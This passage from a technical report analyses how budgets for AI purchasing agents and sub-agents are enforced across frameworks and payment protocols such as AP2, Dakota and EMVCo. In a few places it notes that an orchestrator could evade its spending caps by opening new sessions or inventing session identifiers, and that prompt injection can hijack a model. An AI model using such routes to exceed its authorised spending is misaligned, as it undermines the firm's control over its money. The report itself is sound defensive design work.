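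Khan prevents some of these mistakes before the program runs. In most programming languages, a programmer can pass the same budget to two sub-agents by accident. The language Rust has ownership types, which let a program move a value from one place to another without copying it. In simplified form:

```
budget = new_budget(1000)
(a, b) = split(budget, 600)   # a has 600, b has 400
start_agent(a)
start_agent(a)                # error: a has already moved
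```

The compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects the last line. A program may still discard a budget unused, which is harmless because it can only reduce spending.

Ownership types don't enforce the dollar limit itself. The running program still has to estimate each cost, reserve it and rely on the provider to report the actual charge. A lock on the budget also prevents overspending, as in Khan's earlier test, but a programmer can forget to use the lock, whereas the compiler checks ownership automatically. None of the 21 agent projects in Khan's catalogue of overruns is written in Rust, and most of the incidents involved Python, which has no such check.

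Ownership types also can't prevent a program from creating a second $1,000 budget from nothing. Khan lets only approved parts of the program create budgets. The protection applies only within a single running program, so two copies can each start with $1,000.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) puts the check in the software that signs cryptocurrency payments. The software accepts a new sub-agent only if it can reserve the sub-agent's limits from the parent's remaining budget. Each purchase by the sub-agent also counts against the parent's budget, so an implementation has to subtract the purchase from the reservation. Otherwise it will deduct the money twice, which is safe but wastes part of the budget.

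The guarantee fails if a compromised agent can reach the signing functions directly. It also applies to each asset separately. A dollar-backed token on two blockchains counts as two assets, so a firm that allows $1,000 a day on each allows $2,000 a day in total.

### What the tests cover

The published tests give much better evidence for attenuation than for conservation:

| Design | Test | Result |
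|---|---|---|
| *AIP* | 100 attempts to widen a parent's authority | Verifiers rejected all 100 |
| Muruaga | 99 chains of two to eight delegations | All 99 gave the expected result |
| Ye and Tan | 50 research tasks, each divided among three agents | No over-allocation, but one agent overspent |
| Khan | 60 runs with budgets divided among sub-agents | No run exceeded its total |
| *Concordat* | Airline tasks with customers who resist confirming changes | No unconfirmed changes; budgets not part of the test |
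| Wang | 208 software tests | Security and speed results still to come |

The overspending agent had a budget of 40,000 tokens and used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as successful enforcement because the software caught the agent, and their conservation test concerns how the orchestrator allocates tokens. But software that receives a model call's token count only when the call ends can't stop a large call midway. The three agents shared 100,000 tokens, so a reserve of 10–15% wouldn't have covered the extra 16,000 by itself. The agents could still have stayed within the shared total if the other two had used less than their shares.

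### Where a product's budget ends

Several products let sub-agents share a budget, but the shared budget often covers only one session. The budgets described here limit only fees for AI models, so a firm would have to track its agents' purchases separately.

Docker's *Budget*, part of the software company's documentation for its agent tools, describes a single budget shared by all the sub-agents in a session, so starting more sub-agents doesn't raise the limit. A shared budget satisfies conservation without being divided among the agents, because all their spending counts toward the same total. Developers can also set smaller limits for particular agents, but reaching one stops the whole run, so a faulty sub-agent can still halt the others' work.

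Each new session starts with a fresh budget, and restarting the software resets the count even if the agents resume an old conversation. Five instances in five sessions would therefore have five budgets, like the firm's five purchasing agents. Docker checks spending only between turns. A model with no listed price adds nothing to the dollar total, although the software shows a warning.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a similar limit in software that forwards requests to AI models. LiteLLM recognises a session by an identifier that the caller sends with each request. Sub-agents that send their orchestrator's identifier share one limit of, say, $5, but a sub-agent that makes up a new identifier gets its own $5. LiteLLM can reject requests that have no identifier, but that doesn't ensure that sub-agents send the orchestrator's. The spending count also expires after an hour by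 default, so a long job may get a fresh budget partway through.

The car_multi library, which coordinates groups of agents, checks the total recorded spending before it starts each agent. According to comments in its source file *budget.rs*, a group that starts in parallel can therefore exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is $10 and five agents will cost $4 each. All five checks happen while the recorded total is zero, so all five agents start and together spend $20.

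The developers accept this overshoot on purpose and warn others in a comment not to add a lock. They also offer a strict limit on the number of agents, which the software can enforce exactly because the number is known before anything starts. In one of their tests, 16 parallel processes tried 1,600 times to start an agent under a limit of 50, and exactly 50 attempts succeeded. Combined with a hard cap on each agent, this limit would also bound a firm's total.

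However, car_multi doesn't apply the limit to the main agent that the user starts, and it doesn't count what an agent spent before it failed.

### What conservation costs

Budgets for sub-agents can leave money unusable, as fixed quotas do, and each extra level makes this worse. If an orchestrator divides $1,000 equally among five sub-agents and each does the same, the 25 agents at the bottom have $40 each. None can buy a $90 chair, although together they have $1,000. Reserves add to the problem, since only about $614 of the $1,000 gets through three levels if each level keeps back 15%.

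Ye and Tan's pool helps agents that need money after others have finished, but not while the others are still holding it. An orchestrator could instead give each sub-agent $100 at first and more on request. This would leave less money idle, but it would require extra messages, and sub-agents would have to wait if the orchestrator was busy.

The orchestrator also has to divide the money before it knows what the work will cost. Ye and Tan suggest dividing it according to expected difficulty, or equally if the difficulty is unknown. Agents can also request amounts, but the orchestrator then needs to cap the requests in case some agents ask for too much.

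Budgets that are too small can stop useful work. Ye and Tan gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems, with and without limits. The limits cut average token use by 90%, but the share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the token budget from the effect of fewer revisions.

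For purchases, a firm can avoid most of these costs by letting sub-agents draw on the same central ledger as its other instances.

Whether starting a sub-agent should need permission depends largely on which rule governs its budget. Under attenuation alone, each new sub-agent puts another $1,000 at risk, so starting one is a spending decision that someone should approve. A new sub-agent doesn't increase the amount at risk under conservation, so a firm can let orchestrators start as many as they can fund. The firm may still have other reasons to require permission, such as when a sub-agent would get access to a supplier account.

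Wang requires a person to sign for every new sub-agent, even though its budget comes out of its parent's. This is hard to keep up if an orchestrator starts dozens of sub-agents in an afternoon. Wang warns that someone who receives 50 review requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading carefully.

A person's attention is more useful on new top-level budgets, because these do raise the total. An orchestrator can get around conservation entirely if it can open a new session, invent a session identifier or start another copy of the program. The firm should reserve those powers for a manager or for software the orchestrator can't control.

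## Aggregate limits in agent payment protocols and card programs

A firm with a single top-level budget still needs someone to refuse any payment that would exceed it. Google, Mastercard, Visa, Stripe and others have built payment systems for AI agents, and most let users limit an agent's spending. But the limits usually apply to one credential at a time, and the firm's five instances may each use a different one.

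### A purchase under AP2

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in late 2025. By early 2026 it had more than 60 partners, including the payment processors Adyen and Worldpay, according to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026). Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. In late August 2026, AP2's documentation still featured version 0.2.

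The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate for each purchase. A checkout mandate proves to the seller that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one order. If the user is present, they see the final order and sign closed mandates for it. If they won't be present, they sign open mandates in advance, which set limits that AP2 calls constraints and contain the agent's public key. The agent then signs a closed mandate for each purchase with the matching private key.

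Say a manager at the firm signs open mandates for office supplies, with a limit of $1,000 per payment. An instance finds toner for $900, and the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The seller sends the instance a signed copy of the order.
2. The instance signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, which both contain a code calculated from that order.
3. The instance sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, which is a company that holds the firm's payment details, such as a digital wallet.
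4. The credential provider checks the signatures and confirms that $900 is within the limit. If a card network is involved, it does the same. The instance then receives a payment token.
5. The instance gives the seller the token and the checkout mandate. The seller checks the mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this order.
6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

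The seller normally sees only the checkout mandate, but any budget is in the payment mandate. A seller who accepts an order therefore usually has no warning that it takes the firm over its ceiling, which makes it harder for the firm to escape the contract.

### What the budget adds up

Three constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* matter most for spending. An amount range sets the smallest and largest single payment. A recurrence constraint lets the agent use the mandate more than once, either on demand or at intervals from daily to yearly, and can cap the number of payments. A budget limits the total amount paid.

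The budget rule is *s* + *p* ≤ *B*, where *B* is the budget, *s* is what the agent has already spent under the mandate and *p* is the new payment. With a $3,000 budget, three payments of $900 bring *s* to $2,700. A fourth would bring the total to $3,600, so the credential provider must refuse it. This rule is stronger than the ceiling in an *AIP* token, because verifiers compare that ceiling only with the parent's ceiling.

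But the budget covers only payments under one mandate. If the manager signs five mandates with budgets of $1,000 each, all five $900 payments pass. Version 0.2 has no constraint on a user's total spending across mandates, and no later version appears to add one. The first version's roadmap, in AP2's documentation, listed transactions with several merchants as a long-term goal. That could let an agent book a flight and a hotel together, but it wouldn't limit the user's total spending.

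The budget also applies to the whole life of the mandate, so a firm that wants to spend at most $3,000 a day needs a new mandate every day. Setting the recurrence to daily doesn't help, because that allows only one payment a day.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts an hour. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a misused mandate, but they can weaken a spending cap if each new mandate brings a new budget. An instance that received a new mandate with a $1,000 budget every hour could spend $8,000 in an eight-hour day.

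A firm should also check the units. AP2 gives payment amounts in cents, so $199 appears as 19900, but the sample budget is 1000.00 and the documentation doesn't state its unit. If the firm entered 300000 to mean $3,000 in cents and the credential provider read it as dollars, the agents would have a budget of $300,000.

### Who keeps the count

The credential provider and any card network have to check the budget before the agent can pay. This works well if one provider handles every payment under the mandate. But a mandate can allow several payment methods, such as a card and a bank transfer service, which different companies may provide. If two companies each counted only the payments they saw, they could together approve $6,000 under a mandate with a $3,000 budget. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows companies to share information about mandates but leaves the arrangements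 to them. The firm can avoid the problem by using one credential provider for all its payment methods.

Other designs deliberately use one system to check each payment and another to track the total. MPCP's *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)* describes a verifier that checks only whether the current payment is within the authorised budget. It keeps no record of earlier payments, so with a $3,000 budget it would accept all five payments of $900. The session authority tracks the total and should refuse to authorise the fourth. This lets many verifiers work in parallel without sharing data, but they can't catch a mistake in the session authority's count.

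AP2 also lets anyone define a new constraint by publishing its format and the method for checking it. The firm could define one that allows a payment only if a shared ledger has reserved the money. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a company to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failing. The firm's agents would therefore stay under the ceiling, but they couldn't buy through any company that hadn't adopted the new constraint.

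### Two orders under one mandate

An agent may need to try more than one seller. Suppose it has a mandate to buy one printer. It orders from seller A, gets no reply, and orders from seller B. If both orders go through, the firm has bought two printers.

AP2 tries to prevent this by forbidding the agent to present a mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. The agent can't treat a missing response as a rejection, for the same reason that a ledger should keep counting a payment whose outcome is unknown. Read literally, the rule would also stop an agent from making a second payment under a recurring mandate after the first succeeded, so it is presumably meant for mandates that cover a single purchase.

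The agent's own software has to follow this rule. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, check each closed mandate before signing it. The AI model would request a signature, and the code would not sign if an earlier order was still unresolved.

The security page instead assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the AI model. This may be a drafting error, because the same page treats every model as a possible attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A firm should assign the duty to deterministic code and keep the private key where the model can't reach it.

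Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A firm that wants this protection should ask for it in its contract.

Deterministic code can enforce a cap on total spending only if it tracks every payment. If each of the five instances runs its own copy of the code with its own mandate, each copy tracks only about a fifth of the firm's spending. The firm would do better to run one signing service for all five, with one private key and one $3,000 mandate. The service could check and record each payment in one step, like a gateway, and the credential provider's count would be a second check.

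AP2's designers say that one agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but version 0.2 leaves this out, so an orchestrator has no standard way to hand, say, $200 of its budget to a sub-agent. The sub-agents could instead send their orders to the same signing service, or a manager could sign a separate mandate for each sub-agent, with budgets that add up to no more than the ceiling.

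### Stopping a mandate from working twice

Checking whether a mandate has been reused adds little overhead, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a study from eBay. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks in which someone resubmitted a valid mandate or redirected it to a different task or seller. An agent's ordinary retry can have the same effect as a resubmitted mandate.

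The paper compared two verifiers. The basic one checked only the mandate's signature and expiry. The other also checked that the task, agent and seller matched those in the signed mandate, and it recorded a unique number from each mandate so that it could reject any number already recorded. It looked up and recorded the number in one atomic operation.

| Verifier | Same mandate resubmitted | Mandate redirected elsewhere |
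|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Stopped none | Stopped none |
| With the task, agent and seller check | Stopped none | Stopped all |
| With the unique number check | Stopped all | Stopped none |
| With both checks | Stopped all | Stopped all |

In the reported test, the verifier with both checks took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second and didn't reject any legitimate requests. Checking the signature took most of that time, and recording the number took about one millisecond. The record of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes of memory at its peak.

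The 0% and 100% results aren't surprising, because the basic verifier had no check that could catch a valid mandate sent twice. The study also used a simulated seller and predates version 0.2, which ties every closed mandate to one order and so should stop some of the redirected mandates. The cost finding is more useful because it suggests payment companies could afford to make this protection standard.

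However, the check wouldn't cap the firm's spending. Five instances with five mandates would present five different numbers, and all would pass. A verifier could use a similar operation to update a running total, but all of the firm's payments would then have to update the same record one at a time.

### Card programs and tokens

Mastercard's Agent Pay program registers and authenticates AI agents before they can pay on its network, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, explains that a registered agent uses an agentic token, a secure credential that replaces the card number.

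In March 2026 Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google to work with AP2 and other protocols. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links a cardholder's identity and instructions to what the agent did. Mastercard planned to add it to Agent Pay within months. An internet draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists limits these instructions can contain, including amount ranges, budgets and recurrence.

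A record like this should help settle disputes about what a cardholder authorised, but it doesn't combine several authorisations into one limit. If the manager signs five authorisations for $1,000 each, the records will be strong evidence that the firm authorised $5,000 in total.

Visa Intelligent Commerce also gives agents tokens in place of card numbers. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began working on common standards for identifying agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each company will keep its own risk controls, so the standards alone won't give the three a shared total of agents' spending.

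Identifying an agent is also different from identifying its principal. A shopping assistant with a million users might have one registration, so a limit on the registered agent would combine strangers' spending. A firm running five instances might have one registration or five, and if it has five, a limit on each could miss most of the firm's spending.

Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases inside ChatGPT, uses Shared Payment Tokens. As tianpan.co explains, the buyer's card details never reach the agent's platform. Stripe instead issues a token good only for the purchase the buyer authorised. This strongly protects against an agent overpaying for one order, but five tokens for $900 each still allow $4,500 in total spending.

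Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, have their own spending controls. Eco's *AI Agent Spend Controls* lists several, including single-use authorisations and on-chain allowances. An allowance lets a named spender take up to a set amount of one token from one wallet. If five instances each have a $1,000 allowance from the same wallet, together they can spend $5,000, or the wallet's whole balance if that is less.

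| System | What the limit attaches to |
|---|---|
| AP2 | An open mandate and the agent key in it |
| Verifiable Intent | A signed authorisation linked to a card |
| Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce | An agent's token for a card |
| Shared Payment Token | A token for one purchase |
| On-chain allowance | One spender, one wallet and one digital token |
| Dakota | A mandate and the signer it names |
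| Issuer's credit limit | A card account |

None of these limits caps a principal's total spending across all payment methods. The credit limit comes closest, but a card from another issuer has its own limit.

### Budgets that start again

If a limit attaches to a mandate, replacing the mandate can reset the spending count. Customers of the stablecoin platform Dakota once couldn't change a mandate, so raising a monthly limit from $10,000 to $20,000 meant cancelling the old mandate and creating a new one. An agent that had already spent $9,000 could then spend another $20,000, for a total of $29,000 that month.

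Dakota's *Amend a mandate* describes the fix, which is in early access. A customer can now add a new version of the rule to the same mandate, and earlier spending still counts. Someone other than the mandate's signer has to sign the change. Their signature covers the version number, so nobody can reuse it to approve a later change.

The fix also covers budgets for individual payees by requiring a customer who adds a payee to have an overall limit on the amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee's budget is unused.

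A customer can amend only a mandate's amounts and list of payees. Changing the currency, the network, or the period from monthly to weekly still requires cancelling the mandate and creating another, which resets the count of what the agent has spent. A customer who does this partway through a month should subtract what the agent has already spent from the new mandate's first limit. A customer can also bypass the fix by creating a second mandate alongside the first. Dakota enforces mandates separately for each signer, so five instances with their own signers and mandates would have five budgets.

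Limits can also reset at a time a firm doesn't expect. Dakota's periods follow Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so in New York in winter, a daily limit resets at 7 p.m. Agents with a $3,000 daily limit could spend $2,700 at 6.55 p.m. and another $2,700 ten minutes later, for a total of $5,400 in one local day.

Finally, Dakota checks scheduled payments against the limit only when they are due. The firm's instances could promise $900 to each of five suppliers and schedule all five payments for the same day. Under a $3,000 limit, Dakota would refuse the last two payments, but the firm would still owe those two suppliers $1,800. Because the limit applies only to payments, the firm needs its own ledger to cap what its instances promise.

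Version 0.2 of AP2 has a similar weakness because it has no rule that carries spending over from an expired mandate to its replacement. A more reliable system would record spending against the principal, as a registry of commitments would.

### EMVCo's shared record

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for card payments by AI agents and invited comments until the end of the month. The draft introduces "Intent Services", a shared layer that payment companies could use before, during and after a payment to record, look up and update what the consumer had authorised.

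PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 fits within the limit, and the next two may also fit. A fourth could push the total over $300, although the card is still valid and the seller has done nothing wrong. A company that sees only the fourth purchase can't tell whether the total is over the limit.

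Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, says the group is focusing on cases where someone must track an authorisation over time, including cumulative budgets. Intent Services would complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent. A signature can prove that the consumer agreed to $300, and the shared record could show that $40 is left.

How much this would help the firm depends on details that EMVCo has not settled. The service would need to check and reserve each amount in one step, and it would need a rule for which authorisations share a budget. If the firm registered five authorisations for $1,000 each, the service could track all five correctly and still let $4,500 through. The work also centres on consumers who use cards, so it may not cover a firm's purchasing agents, and it wouldn't cover stablecoin wallets.

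The comment period has ended. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the service as a proposal on 2 October, and EMVCo doesn't appear to have announced a revised version since. No company has to adopt the service.

### Five agents with one card

In the simplest case, all five instances pay with one company card that has $10,000 of available credit. Each tries to spend $900, and the result depends on how the firm has set up its limits:

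| Arrangement | Payments that go through | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five AP2 mandates with $1,000 budgets | 5 | $4,500 |
| Five Shared Payment Tokens for $900 each | 5 | $4,500 |
| One AP2 mandate with a $3,000 budget, used through one signing service | 3 | $2,700 |
| A $3,000 daily limit on the card, checked before each approval | 3 | $2,700 |

In the first two arrangements, the agents stay within every limit and still exceed the firm's ceiling. The card limit is the easiest to set up, and it works even if the firm accidentally starts more instances. It also counts purchases that people make with the same card, so the agents should have a card to themselves. The AP2 mandate can add rules about what the agents buy and from whom.

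### Several cards and a wallet

Now suppose instances 1 and 2 use a card from one bank, instances 3 and 4 use a card from another, and instance 5 uses a stablecoin wallet. The firm wants to be careful, so it sets a daily limit of $3,000 on all three:

| Payment method | Limit | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| First card | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Second card | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Wallet | $3,000 | $900 |
| **Total** | **$9,000** | **$4,500** |

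Every payment goes through, and more instances could spend up to $9,000.

A shared record for cards would solve only part of this problem. If Intent Services existed and both banks applied a single $3,000 budget, the banks would approve three card payments and refuse the fourth. Card spending would stop at $2,700, but the wallet's $900 would bring the total to $3,600.

The firm could fix this by dividing its ceiling. If it allotted $2,000 to the two cards together and $1,000 to the wallet, two card payments and one wallet payment would go through, totaling $2,700. Without a shared record for the cards, the firm would need three separate limits, such as $1,000 for each payment method.

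The firm could instead use an outside service that tracks total spending across payment methods. One vendor's software, listed on the directory ecosyste.ms, offers a hosted verifier that reserves part of an agent's budget before the agent pays by any method. Like the firm's own gateway, such a verifier helps only if the agents can't pay without it.

### When the credit limit is the only total

If the firm has no gateway and no limit on the card itself, its agents can spend at most min(*M*, *F*) on each payment method, where *M* is the total of all the budgets the firm has granted for that method and *F* is the available credit or balance. The most they can spend overall is the sum of min(*M*, *F*) across all methods.

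With one card, $10,000 of credit and five $1,000 mandates, *M* is $5,000 and *F* is $10,000, so the mandates are the tighter limit. With ten mandates, the two are equal. With fifty, *M* is $50,000, but the credit limit still stops spending at about $10,000. If agents can keep getting new mandates or tokens, only the credit limit caps their total spending. If they use cards from several issuers, no single limit caps the total, because each issuer applies its own.

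A credit limit is a poor substitute for a spending ceiling. The issuer bases the limit on how much it expects the firm to repay, which may be far more than the firm wants its agents to spend. The issuer may also raise the limit. And because the limit applies to what the firm owes, paying the bill makes the full amount available again.

A card with a $3,000 credit limit doesn't quite solve the problem either. If the agents spend $2,700 on Monday and the firm doesn't pay the bill until the end of the month, they have only $300 left on Tuesday.

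A prepaid card or wallet fits a daily ceiling better. The firm should top up the balance to $3,000 each morning. If $300 is left from Monday, it should add $2,700 on Tuesday, because adding the full $3,000 each day would let unspent money build up. It should also turn off automatic refills.
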